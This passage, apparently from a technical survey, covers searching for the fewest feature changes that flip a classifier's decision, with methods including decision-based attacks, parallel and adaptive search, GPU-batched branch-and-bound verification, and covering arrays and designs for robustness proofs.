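Decision-based attacks avoid this problem by starting from an instance that already has the opposite decision and moving back towards the original. With all four features set to 1, the loan model approves. Undoing d and then c keeps the approval, but undoing either a or b would lose it, so the search ends with a and b, the smallest set of changes that flips the decision. Undoing changes in a different order can lead to a larger set. In the version where c, d and e each add 0.8, a search that starts with all five features changed and undoes a first will then undo b as well and end with three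 changes.

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to tabular data. The attack ranks features by SHAP value, which estimates how much each contributes to the prediction. It makes larger and larger changes, mainly to the highest-ranked features, until the decision flips. It then repeatedly halves the gap between the last instance with the original decision and the first with the new one. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values, one at a time, as long as the decision stays flipped.

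They tested eight models, including random forests and boosted trees, on five datasets, with a limit of ten iterations. The success rate was between 95% and 100% in every case. For credit card approvals, it was 95.9% on a random forest and 95.8% on boosted trees, with an average of ten iterations on both.

Kazoom and colleagues don't report how many features the attack changed, so the results can't show whether two or three changes are enough. One dataset, which describes a balance scale, has only four features, and the attack on boosted trees took 5.6 iterations on average, enough to change all of them. The correct class in this dataset depends on the weights and their distances from the centre, so changing these features can change the correct class, and the new prediction may be right.

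The results show that the attack can flip most decisions on these datasets, but not how many model evaluations it needs. One iteration can need several, and computing the SHAP values takes many more unless the attacker has direct access to the model.

### Comparing methods at equal numbers of evaluations

A fair comparison runs every method on the same instances, with the same change budget and the same allowed values, and records the share of decisions flipped after, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 evaluations. The count has to include failed attacks and any evaluations used to rank features. Averaging the count over successful attacks alone, as Bao and colleagues do, makes a method look efficient if it succeeds only on easy instances. Randomized methods need several runs.

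Gradients should be counted separately from evaluations, since one gradient gives information about every feature and typically takes as much computation as a few evaluations. For each instance, CAPGD computes about 20 gradients, while MOEVA uses about 10,000 evaluations, which explains most of the difference in speed. The shortcut for tree ensembles doesn't evaluate whole instances, so its running time on the same machine is a better measure than its number of evaluations. Waiting time also depends on how many evaluations can run at once, which the next section covers.

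Even when methods use the same number of evaluations, the best one depends on the model. If the 30-feature model is linear and the smallest flip has three changes, greedy search finds a smallest flip within 783 evaluations, while random search may have to look for one combination among almost three million. Now suppose that the only flip within a budget of two changes is a pair like a and b, which gain nothing when changed separately, and that other features have small gains. Greedy search never finds that pair, but testing 1,000 different random pairs gives a 2.8% chance of finding it, and testing 10,000 gives a 28% chance.

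A test set should therefore include some instances that only a joint change can flip. Exact search can identify these, as well as the instances that have no flip within the budget. Without that information, a 70% success rate could mean that the method missed flips in the other 30% of instances or that those instances had none.

For small budgets, the comparison should also include exhaustive search. In the 30-feature model, testing every combination within a budget of two takes 35,505 evaluations. MOEVA uses more than a quarter as many on each instance and can still miss a harmful pair.

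## Testing combinations in parallel

The time a search takes depends on how many model evaluations it makes and how many can run at once. A round is a batch of evaluations that can all run at once because none depends on another's result.

In the loan model from the first section, none of the tests depends on another's result, so all six pairs and the four single changes can be tested in one round of ten evaluations. The version of greedy search that always makes the best available change also takes ten evaluations if it never retests a changed feature (four in the first step, then three, two and one). But each step starts from the result of the one before, so greedy search needs four rounds. With ten computers, the exhaustive test takes as long as one evaluation, and greedy search takes four times as long.

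The same comparison for the model with 30 features and nine alternative values each gives:

| Method | Evaluations | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of up to two changes | 35,505 | 1 |
| Every combination of up to five changes | 8.6 billion | 1 |
| 300 random pairs | 300 | 1 |
| Beam search, width 10, two changes | 2,880 | 2 |
| Greedy search, five changes | up to 1,260 | 5 |
| MOEVA, 100 generations | about 10,000 | about 100 |

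The waiting time depends on the number of evaluations when they run on a single computer, but on the number of rounds when there are enough computers to run all of a round's evaluations at once. Greedy search never has more than 270 evaluations to run at once, so using more than 270 computers would not make it faster.

### Where to divide the work

The simplest way to use many computers is to give each one different instances. An exact search of 10,000 applicants that takes eight hours on one machine takes about eight minutes on 64. But the test can't finish before its slowest search, so if one applicant's search takes 15 minutes, the whole test takes at least that long. Some methods also need results from earlier instances. Cascioli and colleagues' method uses a few hundred completed searches to learn which features to vary, so the other searches have to wait for those.

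Workers (processors or whole machines) can split the list of combinations for a single instance. If each of 64 workers starts at a different one of the first 64 combinations and takes every 64th from there, they cover the list without exchanging data until one finds a flip.

Several copies of a randomised search can run at once. *Marabou 2.0* (2024), which describes a program for verifying neural networks, includes a "portfolio" mode in which every worker tackles the same problem with a different random seed. Suppose a search takes 10 seconds half the time and 1,000 seconds the other half, an average of 505 seconds. With four workers, all four are slow only one time in 16, so the first finishes in about 72 seconds on average. That is seven times faster, but it overstates the benefit of parallelism, because a single worker that stops after 10 seconds and restarts with a new seed needs only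 20 seconds on average.

Evolutionary search can evaluate a whole generation in parallel. MOEVA creates 100 new instances per generation, so it can use at most 100 workers on one original instance. Using more would require a larger generation or several separate populations.

An exact search can also split into parts, but these are harder to divide evenly, as a later part of this section explains.

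### How many more changes parallel testing can cover

A fast computer might evaluate the 30-feature model a million times a second, 100 times the rate assumed in the first section. The next table shows the time needed to test every combination of exactly k changes for one applicant, with one such computer and with 64 that share the work perfectly:

| k | Combinations | One worker | 64 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
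| 5 | 8.4 billion | 2.3 hours | 2.2 minutes |
| 6 | 316 billion | 3.7 days | 82 minutes |
| 7 | 9.7 trillion | 113 days | 42 hours |

Going from k to k + 1 changes multiplies the number of combinations by 9 × (30 - k) / (k + 1). The factor is 37.5 from five to six changes and about 31 from six to seven. Sixty-four workers can therefore test roughly one more changed feature than one worker can in the same time. A company would need about 1,160 workers to test seven changes in the time one worker needs for five.

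With no limit on the number of changes, a million workers each running a million evaluations a second would take about 32 billion years to test all 10^30 instances. If the features are yes/no, each doubling of the workers lets them cover one more feature in the same time, so 64 workers can cover six more features than one worker can.

Parallel computing also leaves the problem NP-hard. If a method could solve it in polynomial time with a number of workers polynomial in the size of the model, one computer could do each worker's share in turn and still finish in polynomial time. For the same reason, parallel computing doesn't get around Soltanalian's result on networks with random noise in their weights. Solving every case in polynomial time by brute force would take an exponential number of workers.

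### Amdahl's law

Few programs divide their work perfectly. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the largest possible speed-up when part of a program has to run on one worker. If s is that part's share of the original running time and N is the number of workers, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 - s) / N)

| Share that can't be divided | 8 workers | 64 workers | 1,000 workers | Limit |
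|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 64 | 1,000 | none |
| 1% | 7.5 | 39 | 91 | 100 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 15 | 20 | 20 |

If 1% of the six-change search could not be divided, 64 workers would need 134 minutes instead of 82. With 5%, they would need 5.7 hours.

Almost all of an exhaustive search can run in parallel, because each worker needs only a copy of the model and a share of the list of combinations. An exact solver has more work that can't be shared, because it must build the integer program and solve the first relaxed problem before it has any branches to share out. If these steps take two seconds of a ten-second search, adding workers can't make the search more than five times faster. A company with thousands of applicants to test can avoid much of this loss by running many searches at once, with one worker on each. Using all the workers on one applicant makes more sense when a single search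 takes hours.

### Reducing the number of rounds

A method's adaptivity is the number of rounds it needs. The number of evaluations in each round may grow only polynomially with n, the number of possible changes. If the change budget k is fixed, every combination can be tested in one round. If k grows with n, there are too many combinations to fit in one round, so a method has to use earlier results to choose what to test.

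If the objective is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns, and monotone, meaning that allowing more changes never lowers it, greedy search takes k rounds to reach at least 63% of the largest possible gain. *An Exponential Speedup in Parallel Running Time for Submodular Maximization* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2018) presents an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the same guarantee in O(log n) rounds, where n is the number of possible changes. Squaring n therefore only doubles the number of rounds.

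The method saves rounds by adding a block of changes at a time. It can't just measure each change separately and take the k best, because those may all have the same effect. Suppose there are 20 possible changes and a budget of ten. Ten are duplicates, which gain 1 whether the search makes one of them or all ten. The other ten gain 0.9 each, whatever else changes. Measured separately, the duplicates are the ten best changes, but together they gain only 1. The best choice is one duplicate and nine of the others, which gain 9.1.

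The method of Balkanski and colleagues tests random blocks to detect such overlap. With two blocks of five changes, each block should gain about half of what is still available. If the method allows a 10% shortfall, the target for the first block is about 4.1. The search then goes as follows:

1. It draws many random blocks of five from the 20 changes and finds an average gain of about 3.2, which is below the target.
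2. It measures how much each change adds, on average, to a random block. A duplicate adds only about 0.03, because the block nearly always contains another duplicate. Each of the other changes adds 0.9.
3. It discards the duplicates and draws new blocks from the ten remaining changes. These gain 4.5, so it adds one of them to the solution.

All the tests within a step can run at once. If random blocks fall short of the target, many of the changes in them must add little, so the method can discard a large share of the candidates each time and needs only a logarithmic number of rounds. The best possible gain is unknown in advance, but the method can try several guesses in parallel.

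Useful changes tend to survive this filtering. The blocks that fall short have a low total gain, so the best solution must still add a lot to them. Some of its changes therefore add a lot even when all those blocks are already included, and because returns diminish, they add at least as much to any one block.

The basic method allows any set of up to k changes, so it could try to raise income to both 40,000 and 50,000. But a feature can take only one new value. This rule and the change budget can be expressed together as a matroid constraint. *An Optimal Approximation for Submodular Maximization under a Matroid Constraint* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2018) gives an algorithm that comes close to the 63% guarantee under such constraints in O(log n × log k) rounds.

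The method puts possible changes in a random order that obeys the rule, then tests every starting section of this sequence at once. It adds changes from the front until adding any one of a set share of the remaining candidates would no longer provide enough gain. It then discards those candidates and draws a new sequence.

### Lower limits on the number of rounds

A logarithmic number of rounds can still be more than greedy search needs. *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization* (Li, Liu and Vondrák, 2020) describes several methods that come within ε of the 63% guarantee in O(log n / ε²) rounds. If ε is 0.1, dividing by ε² multiplies the logarithm by 100, though the formula leaves out a constant and so doesn't give the exact number of rounds. Greedy search needs only five rounds for five changes. These methods are therefore more relevant when the budget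 is large, such as when an attacker can replace hundreds of words in a long document.

Li and colleagues also prove that some of these rounds are unavoidable. Balkanski and Singer had already shown that guaranteeing even a 1/log n share of the best gain requires about log n / log log n rounds. Li and colleagues show that with r rounds, for r up to about log n, the guarantee must fall short of 63% by at least an amount proportional to 1/r. Halving the shortfall therefore doubles the number of rounds that this limit requires. With more rounds, the minimum shortfall shrinks faster, in proportion to log²n / r³.

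The proof builds an objective with the possible changes arranged in hidden layers. Knowing one layer makes it possible to identify the next. Until then, tests can't distinguish the next layer from the one after it, so each round can reveal only one layer, however many tests it contains. A method that stops early must build its solution from the outer layers, which give a lower score.

### When sampling misses a pair

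The guarantees don't apply to models in which features have an effect only in combination. In the loan model, a adds 5 to a random pair of features if the pair contains b, and nothing otherwise. With only four features, half of all pairs contain b, so a adds 2.5 on average. So does b, while c adds 1 and d adds 0.5. With a budget of two and a single block of two changes, the filter keeps changes that add at least about 2.4, so it discards c and d and still finds the right pair, which greedy search misses.

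This success depends on the model being small. Suppose there are 30 yes/no features, and all but a and b work like c and d. One pair in 15 contains b, so a now adds only 0.33 on average. The filter discards a and b before the features that add 0.5 or 1. Testing all 435 pairs still finds the flip in one round.

A change can also lower the score, which violates the other condition, monotonicity. The objective becomes monotone if it is defined as the highest score achievable by changing only features in a given group. But computing that score for a large group can require testing every subset of the group, which is the original problem.

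### Branch and bound in parallel

Parallel computing can also speed up branch and bound. This is possible because, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) states, the original problem has a counterexample (an input that flips the decision) exactly when at least one subproblem does. One worker can therefore end the search by finding a flip, but proving that none exists requires the workers to finish every subproblem.

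In the loan example, the solver worked through five problems: the original one, then a = 0 and a = 1, then b = 0 and b = 1 within the second branch. The two problems in each pair can run at the same time, so the five problems take three rounds, and adding workers can make the search at most 5/3 times faster. Larger searches can have thousands of open subproblems at the same time.

A graphics processor (GPU) can handle these in batches because it performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of neural networks in control systems, describes the usual procedure. The verifier creates subproblems by splitting either the range of an input or the two states of a ReLU unit. It then computes limits on the network's output for all the subproblems in parallel and splits the undecided ones again.

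A split on a ReLU unit may do little to tighten these limits, because the basic calculation treats each unit separately. β-CROWN includes the condition from each split in the calculation. This avoids solving a separate linear program for each subproblem (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). The GPU can instead process thousands of subproblems together as one series of matrix multiplications.

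### Sharing the search between machines

Several machines can also divide one search. In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) tested Split-and-Conquer, a method that divides a problem either by input ranges or by the states of the ReLU units. They also simplified the network in parallel before the search. These techniques helped on existing and new test problems, and a preliminary run on a large cloud platform gave promising results.

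The pieces can differ greatly in difficulty. If a company divides a 64-hour search into 64 pieces, one per machine, and 63 of them take half an hour each while the last takes 32.5 hours, the search is only about twice as fast, and 63 machines are idle for most of that time. *Marabou 2.0* divides the remaining work again whenever workers become idle. By default, it splits the input ranges for networks with up to ten inputs, and splits on the states of units for networks with more, such as a model with 30 features.

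When the aim is to find the smallest flip, the workers should also share the best result so far. Once the others learn that one worker has found a flip with two changes, they can discard every branch known to need at least two. Sharing results more often reduces wasted work but takes more communication. Some unnecessary searching is unavoidable, because parallel workers start on branches that a single worker would have discarded before reaching them.

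### A parallel search for few-pixel changes

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses batches of subproblems to prove that no change to a few pixels can flip an image classifier's decision. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, which form about 2.4 trillion sets of five. Each pixel in a set can take a continuous range of values, so testing individual images could never complete the proof.

One part of the method specifies the changed pixels one at a time. It first assumes that a particular pixel changes, along with any four others, and computes a limit on the network's output. If the limit rules out a flip, the method can drop every set that contains that pixel. It does this for all 784 pixels in batches, then moves on to pairs of the remaining pixels. If it ruled out 700 pixels, for example, it would have to check only 3,486 pairs instead of 306,936.

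At each level, the program collects the undecided sets, extends them by one pixel and drops any new set that contains a smaller set already proven safe. It adds pixels only in increasing order of pixel number, so it never creates the same set twice. Each level adds one pixel, so with a budget of five, this part of the search has at most five levels after the start. If sets of five remain undecided, an integer program checks them separately.

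Deng and colleagues used four NVIDIA H100 GPUs and a 48-core processor, with a limit of 30 minutes per image on most networks. They tested only images for which a separate attack had found no flip within the budget. The next table gives the share of these images that the program proved safe and the average time for the successful proofs, for two networks that recognise handwritten digits:

| Pixels changed | Possible sets | Fully connected network, 512 units | Convolutional network, 4,504 units |
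|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 million | 100%, 0.3 s | 100%, 13 s |
| 4 | 15.6 billion | 97%, 10 s | 100%, 25 s |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 91%, 18 s | 95%, 185 s |
| 6 | 316 trillion | 63%, 54 s | 60%, 402 s |

The times exclude images on which the program failed, so they understate the time needed for larger budgets. Each extra pixel multiplies the number of sets by 130 to 195. Four GPUs could not offset that growth by brute force, so most of the progress comes from ruling out many sets at once.

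With a budget of five pixels, the program proved 641 of 740 images safe across 11 networks, compared with 375 for the best earlier program. On convolutional networks, it completed 274 proofs compared with the earlier program's 196, even though it mostly used the same kind of search, which relies on covering designs (explained in the next section). Much of that difference probably comes from batching, because the earlier program can't process subproblems in batches. On one fully connected network, the program proved 49 of 70 images safe by fixing pixels one at a time, and 61 when it combined this method with the covering-design search.

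### Memory limits the size of a batch

A verifier has to store the network's weights, along with other numbers for every subproblem in the batch. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of dividing this data between two NVIDIA A40 GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. Developers already use both to train large models.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculation for each layer between the GPUs. On a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units, it reduced peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. But on deeper networks, the bounds on the output became much looser because the method used a simpler calculation for the intermediate layers.

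To see why, suppose x and y each lie between -1 and 1. Then x + y and x - y both lie between -2 and 2. Their sum is 2x, which also lies between -2 and 2, but a calculation that treats them as unrelated gives a range from -4 to 4. Such errors build up from layer to layer. For a network with two split sections, the limits differed from the single-GPU result by up to about 6, and for one with three sections by up to 792. The limits were still valid, but ones this wide can rarely be used to prove anything.

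Fully sharded data parallelism stores half of each layer's weights on each GPU and reassembles one layer at a time. The arithmetic stays the same, so the results were identical to those from a single GPU. On wide networks, sharding reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% when the verifier computed limits without branching.

It saved nothing once branch and bound began:

| Subproblems per batch | Peak memory, one GPU | Peak memory per GPU, two GPUs |
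|---|---|---|
| 512 | 212 MB | 216 MB |
| 4,096 | 1,537 MB | 1,541 MB |

The weights of this network use only about 1.5 megabytes. Almost all the memory holds settings that the verifier adjusts for each unit in each subproblem, and the second technique doesn't divide these. If memory kept growing at the same rate, a 48-gigabyte GPU could hold roughly 130,000 subproblems for this small network, and fewer for a larger one. Giving each GPU different subproblems would avoid this limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest doing this to make verification faster, but their experiments measured memory use rather than speed.

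The sharded version had no advantage over the single-GPU version when both processed the same number of subproblems. Early runs seemed to show a 27-fold advantage because the single-GPU version automatically enlarged its batches and so did different work.

Credit and fraud models are usually small enough to fit on each machine, so splitting their weights across machines would bring little benefit. Giving each worker a complete copy of the model and a different part of the search is simpler.

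### GPUs in the 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest contest between programs that prove properties of neural networks. Each team chose from cloud machines of equal cost. Most chose one with 32 virtual processors and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, while others chose one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

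The top eight programs all ran on the machine with a GPU, and the three that ran without one came ninth, eleventh and twelfth. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses the batched branch and bound described above, and Vibecheck, in second place, also runs branch and bound on a GPU. But hardware alone doesn't explain the ranking. The fifth-placed program used its GPU for only one method, which gives probabilistic guarantees, and two other programs with GPUs came tenth and last.

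The ranking also doesn't measure speed. A program gets 10 points for any correct answer within the time limit and loses 150 for a wrong one.

A separate test with the winning program gives a better idea of what remains difficult. Kaulen ran it on six image classifiers whose training was designed to make proofs easier, with 10,000 images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It reached no answer for 2,994 of the 60,000 images, or 5%. The share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across models. For one dataset and size of change, the program timed out on 14.3% of images with a wider version of a network, compared with 6.6% with the narrower version.

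The program spent a total of about 35 days on those 2,994 images. Sixty-four machines could do the same work in 13 hours, but with the same time limit per image, they would leave the same images unresolved. These tests allowed small changes to every pixel, so they don't show how often the program would time out when only a few features can change.

### Owners and outsiders

A company that owns a model can copy it to as many machines as it can afford and test it without going through its public website. An outsider usually has to submit inputs to the live system, which may limit the number of queries or take time to answer.

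The two restrictions affect different methods. Suppose a lender accepts 100 applications a day from one person and answers each immediately. Testing all 35,505 combinations of up to two changes would take almost a year, and using more computers wouldn't shorten it. If the lender instead accepts any number of applications but takes a day to answer, the same test takes one day, because the applicant can submit them all at once. An evolutionary search with 100 generations needs less than a third as many applications but takes 100 days.

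A group can get around a per-person limit, though thousands of nearly identical applications may attract attention. An outsider who has obtained a copy of the model faces neither restriction and can search it as its owner can.

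## Covering every small combination with fewer tests

Parallel computing shortens the wait for results but doesn't reduce the number of tests. Software testers reduce that number by covering many pairs of feature values in each test. A test contains a value for every feature, so a well-chosen set of tests can include every pair without a separate test for each.

### Covering arrays

A covering array is a table of tests in which every combination of values for any t features appears in at least one row. Testers call this t-way testing. For the loan model from the first section, five rows cover all the pairs:

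| a, b, c, d | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | -2 | reject |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | -0.5 | reject |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | -0.5 | reject |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3.5 | approve |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | approve |

The model has six pairs of features, each with four possible settings (00, 01, 10 and 11), and the table includes all 24. For example, a and b have the settings 00, 01, 10, 11 and 11 in the five rows.

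The last two rows flip the decision, but each changes three features, so the tester still doesn't know whether two changes are enough. *Combinatorial Methods for Explainable AI* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2020) describes a basic way to locate the cause of a failed software test. The tester lists the combinations in the failed tests and removes any that also appear in a passed test. Here, a flip counts as a failure. Rows 1101 and 1110 each contain four pairs of values that appear in no rejected row, and the only pair they share is a = 1 with b = 1. One more test, with only a and b set to 1, confirms that these two changes are enough.

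If the two rows had flipped for different reasons, the lists might have had nothing in common. The tester would then have had to try the remaining pairs one by one.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out that numeric features need a finite list of values before they can go into an array. The thresholds of a tree ensemble supply a complete list, as the first section explained. The paper also defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid t-way combinations that appear in a set of data. For example, the first two rows of the table contain 12 of the 24 pairs, so their coverage is 50%. A lender could calculate the coverage of its training data and run extra tests on the pairs of values missing from that data.

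### How the size of an array grows

If each feature has v values, an array needs at least v^t rows, because any t features have v^t settings and each row contains only one of them. The number of features affects the row count much less.

To see why, suppose we fill in the rows at random for the model with 30 features and ten values each (the original and nine alternatives). A particular pair of values has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in any one row. There are 43,500 such pairs, and after about 1,100 rows the expected number of missing pairs falls below one. Some table of that size must therefore contain them all. For n features, the same argument shows that about

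v^t × ln(C(n, t) × v^t)

rows are enough:

| t | Fewest possible rows | Enough for 30 features | Enough for 1,000 features | Separate tests of t changes, 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1,100 | 1,800 | 35,235 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 26,000 | 3 million |
| 4 | 10,000 | 194,000 | 337,000 | 180 million |
| 5 | 100,000 | 2.3 million | 4.1 million | 8.4 billion |

Careful construction can produce smaller arrays than random filling. Doubling the number of features adds about 140 rows to the estimate for pairs, while raising t by one multiplies the number of rows by more than ten. At the 10,000 evaluations a second assumed in the first section, testing an array for five-way combinations in the 30-feature model would take about four minutes, compared with 9.7 days for testing each combination separately.

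### What a passed array proves

If no row of a pairwise array flips the decision, no pair of values forces a flip regardless of the other features. The array can still miss a pair that would flip this applicant's decision if changed alone, because other changes in the same row can cancel its effect.

For example, suppose c and d each subtract 4 from the loan score instead of adding to it. Rows 1101 and 1110 then both score 3 - 4 = -1, so the model rejects all five rows of the array. But an application with only a and b set to 1 scores 3, and the model approves it. This can't happen in the original loan model, because c and d only raise the score.

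The rows also differ from the original application in most features. If all ten values of a feature are equally common in the array, an average row changes 27 of the model's 30 features. An applicant with 27 different entries is practically a different person, so a different decision may well be correct. Undoing the changes one at a time leads to a smaller set that still flips the decision, but not necessarily to the smallest.

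Keeping each row within the change budget would solve both problems, but covering arrays would then no longer reduce the number of tests. A row that changes only two features contains only one pair of changes, so testing all 35,235 pairs takes 35,235 rows. Covering arrays can therefore reveal unexpected interactions across the whole range of inputs, but they can't replace an exhaustive search around one applicant.

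### How many features decide a prediction?

T-way testing with a small t assumes that most failures depend on only a few values. Software data collected by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) support this, suggesting that interactions of three or fewer values cause the vast majority of faults and that faults become rapidly rarer from four-way to six-way interactions. But those faults come from code that people wrote, with a limited number of conditions in each part, whereas a trained ensemble can combine hundreds of trees in every decision.

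Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024), from the University of Texas at Arlington and NIST, looked for a similar pattern in classifiers. They used logistic regression, boosted trees and support vector machines, with datasets on adult incomes, mushrooms and breast cancer. For each prediction, they measured the features' contributions with SHAP values, then used a greedy search to find the smallest set of features that determined the result. For most predictions, interactions within a subset of the features were enough to determine the result.

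This suggests that many features have little influence on a given decision, but it does not show that only small changes are worth testing. A set of features that fixes a prediction is different from a set that can change it. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) calls the first a sufficient reason and the second a contrastive reason.

In the loan model, a = 0 alone is a sufficient reason for rejection, because tree 1 then gives -2 and c and d can add at most 1.5. The value b = 0 is also sufficient by itself, so flipping the decision takes two changes, one to a and one to b. In general, every flip has to change at least one feature in every sufficient set.

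The difference can be much larger. Suppose a model approves an application only if ten yes/no features are all 1. For an applicant with ten zeros, any one of them is enough to guarantee rejection, but flipping the decision takes ten changes, so testing every combination of up to three would not find a flip. For an applicant with ten ones, all ten are needed to guarantee approval, and changing any one of them leads to rejection.

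Features do not interact in a logistic regression score, so a small deciding set there means that some features contribute a lot, not that interactions are small. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, warn that SHAP can mislead because it ignores interactions between features. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) refers to classifiers for which even exact SHAP scores rank features with no influence above the most influential ones. A greedy search that starts from such a ranking may select more features than necessary.

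Ranking features one at a time can miss the combinations that work. Kuhn and colleagues looked for features that distinguish a tortoise from the non-reptiles in a database that describes animals by 16 features. No single feature or pair was enough, but several groups of three were, such as having no teeth, having four legs and not living in water. The three strongest individual features were having four legs, having no teeth and being about the size of a cat, but together they did not single out the tortoise because many other animals in the database have all three.

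Even if three features determine 99% of predictions, an attacker may find the combination they want in the remaining 1%. The study by Khadka and colleagues therefore supports testing small combinations first more than it supports testing only those.

### Predicting larger combinations from smaller ones

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tests every combination of one or two changes and predicts the results for three or four. Each change is a perturbation, such as blur or extra brightness, that can alter every pixel of an image and has a severity from 0 (absent) to 5. Each test applies one combination of severities to a whole dataset and records the share of correct answers.

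With three perturbations there are 6^3 = 216 tests:

| Perturbations used | Number of tests | What TestifAI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | runs it |
| 1 | 15 | runs them |
| 2 | 75 | runs them |
| 3 | 125 | predicts them |

Perturbations often interact, so TestifAI trains a random forest of 100 trees on the measured results and uses it to predict the others. If perturbations acted independently, multiplication would be enough, and a model that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate perturbations would be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three.

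Arif and colleagues tried this on four image tasks, including traffic signs and driving scenes, and one language task. They report an aggregate error of less than 7% for combinations of three and four perturbations. Individual predictions can be further off. In the three-perturbation experiment, more than 90% of the errors were within 10 percentage points, but this includes the tests used to train the forest. The hardest group was the 27 tests in which all three severities were at least 3, none of which were used in training. The predicted average accuracy for this group was off by 10.9 points on the worst of the five tasks.

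Skipping the 125 largest combinations reduces the number of model evaluations by 58%. TestifAI also stops a test early when accuracy no longer changes between batches of inputs. Stopping early increased the saving to 62–83% on the image tasks but did not increase it on the language task. The paper's summary rounds these results to 60–80%.

The forest's predictions were worse when the researchers trained it on the same number of tests drawn at random from all combinations. With four perturbations, only 171 of the 1,296 combinations involve two or fewer, yet training on those gave an average error about as low as with three.

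### Interactions that prediction cannot detect

A method with low average error can still miss a rare harmful interaction. Suppose one loan model rejects everyone and another approves only applicants whose a, b and c are all 1. For an applicant whose four features are all 0, the two models give identical results on every test that changes at most two features. Any method that uses only those results must make the same prediction for both models when a, b and c all change, so it will be wrong about one of them. A better forest, or more data from the same tests, wouldn't help.

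Arif and colleagues acknowledge that TestifAI may misjudge models with higher-order effects that don't show up in single or paired tests. They recommend running a few three-way tests when such effects seem likely, and found that this improved the predictions. But a small sample helps mainly when the interaction is common. If only one of the 3 million triples in the 30-feature model flips the decision, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.03% chance of including it.

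The program also differs in that it measures accuracy over many inputs. A combination that flips one input in 1,000 lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, far less than the usual error of the predictions. Missing such a combination may be acceptable when estimating how a camera system performs in fog and poor light, where the average result matters, but not when an attacker can choose both the input and the combination. The paper excludes gradient-based attacks because they have no meaningful severity levels.

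### Covering designs for proofs

Unlike a single test, a proof can settle many combinations at once. If it shows that a model's decision stays the same however a block of features varies, it also covers every smaller combination within that block, because keeping a feature at its original value is one of the possibilities.

In the loan example, if a, c and d vary while b stays at 0, Tree 1 always gives -2 and the other trees add at most 1.5, so the model rejects every such application. This one calculation proves that three pairs are safe: a with c, a with d, and c with d. The block of b, c and d is safe for the same reason, which adds b with c and b with d. The third check covers the only remaining pair, a with b, which flips the decision. Checking each pair separately would have taken six checks.

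A covering design is a collection of blocks, each containing k of v features, such that every set of t features lies inside at least one block. A well-known example is the Fano plane, which has seven points and these seven blocks:

- {1, 2, 3}
- {3, 4, 5}
- {1, 5, 7}
- {1, 4, 6}
- {2, 5, 6}
- {3, 6, 7}
- {2, 4, 7}

Seven features form 21 pairs, and each block of three features contains three pairs. The seven blocks therefore cover all 21 pairs exactly once, and fewer than seven blocks of three could not cover them all.

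Larger blocks reduce the number of checks further. Chen and colleagues' method for merging the leaves of tree ensembles needed 435 runs to check every pair among 30 features. If we instead divide the features into six groups of five and make a block from every two groups, we get 15 blocks of ten features. Any two features come from at most two groups, so some block contains both, and 15 successful runs prove that every pair is safe.

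A block can fail even when it contains no small flip. In the earlier version of the loan model where c, d and e each add 0.8, the block of all three fails, although no two of them are enough for a flip. The proof can also fail because the verifier uses rough limits on the output. In either case, the search has to divide the block into smaller ones.

### How Calzone proves that few-pixel changes are safe

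Calzone, a 2023 program, uses covering designs to check whether changing a few pixels can flip an image classifier's decision. If four pixels can change, a 784-pixel image has about 16 billion sets of pixels to rule out. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes how Calzone works and presents a faster successor, CoVerD.

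For a budget of t pixels, Calzone proceeds as follows:

1. It draws 400 random blocks of each size up to 99 pixels and measures how often, and how fast, a verifier can prove them safe.
2. It uses these measurements to choose a series of decreasing block sizes that should take the least total time.
3. It takes a covering design with the largest of these sizes from a database and divides its blocks among several GPUs.
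4. The verifier, GPUPoly, tries to prove each block safe. It never accepts an unsafe block, but it sometimes fails on a safe one.
5. When a block fails, Calzone replaces it with smaller blocks that cover all of its sets of t pixels.
6. If a block of only t pixels fails, an integer program determines whether those pixels can flip the decision.

If the search finishes, its answer is exact. Using larger blocks greatly reduces the number to check, but many of them fail, whereas small blocks usually pass.

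Calzone often failed to finish within five hours when five pixels could change, partly because its covering designs were too large. For four pixels, the designs had on average about four times as many blocks as the best general lower limit, and for five pixels, more than eight times as many.

### How CoVerD uses fewer blocks

Some geometric constructions, including the one that produces the Fano plane, give very small coverings, but only for certain numbers of points. No suitable construction has exactly 784 points, so CoVerD starts from a larger geometry, picks 784 of its points at random to represent the pixels and deletes the other points from every block.

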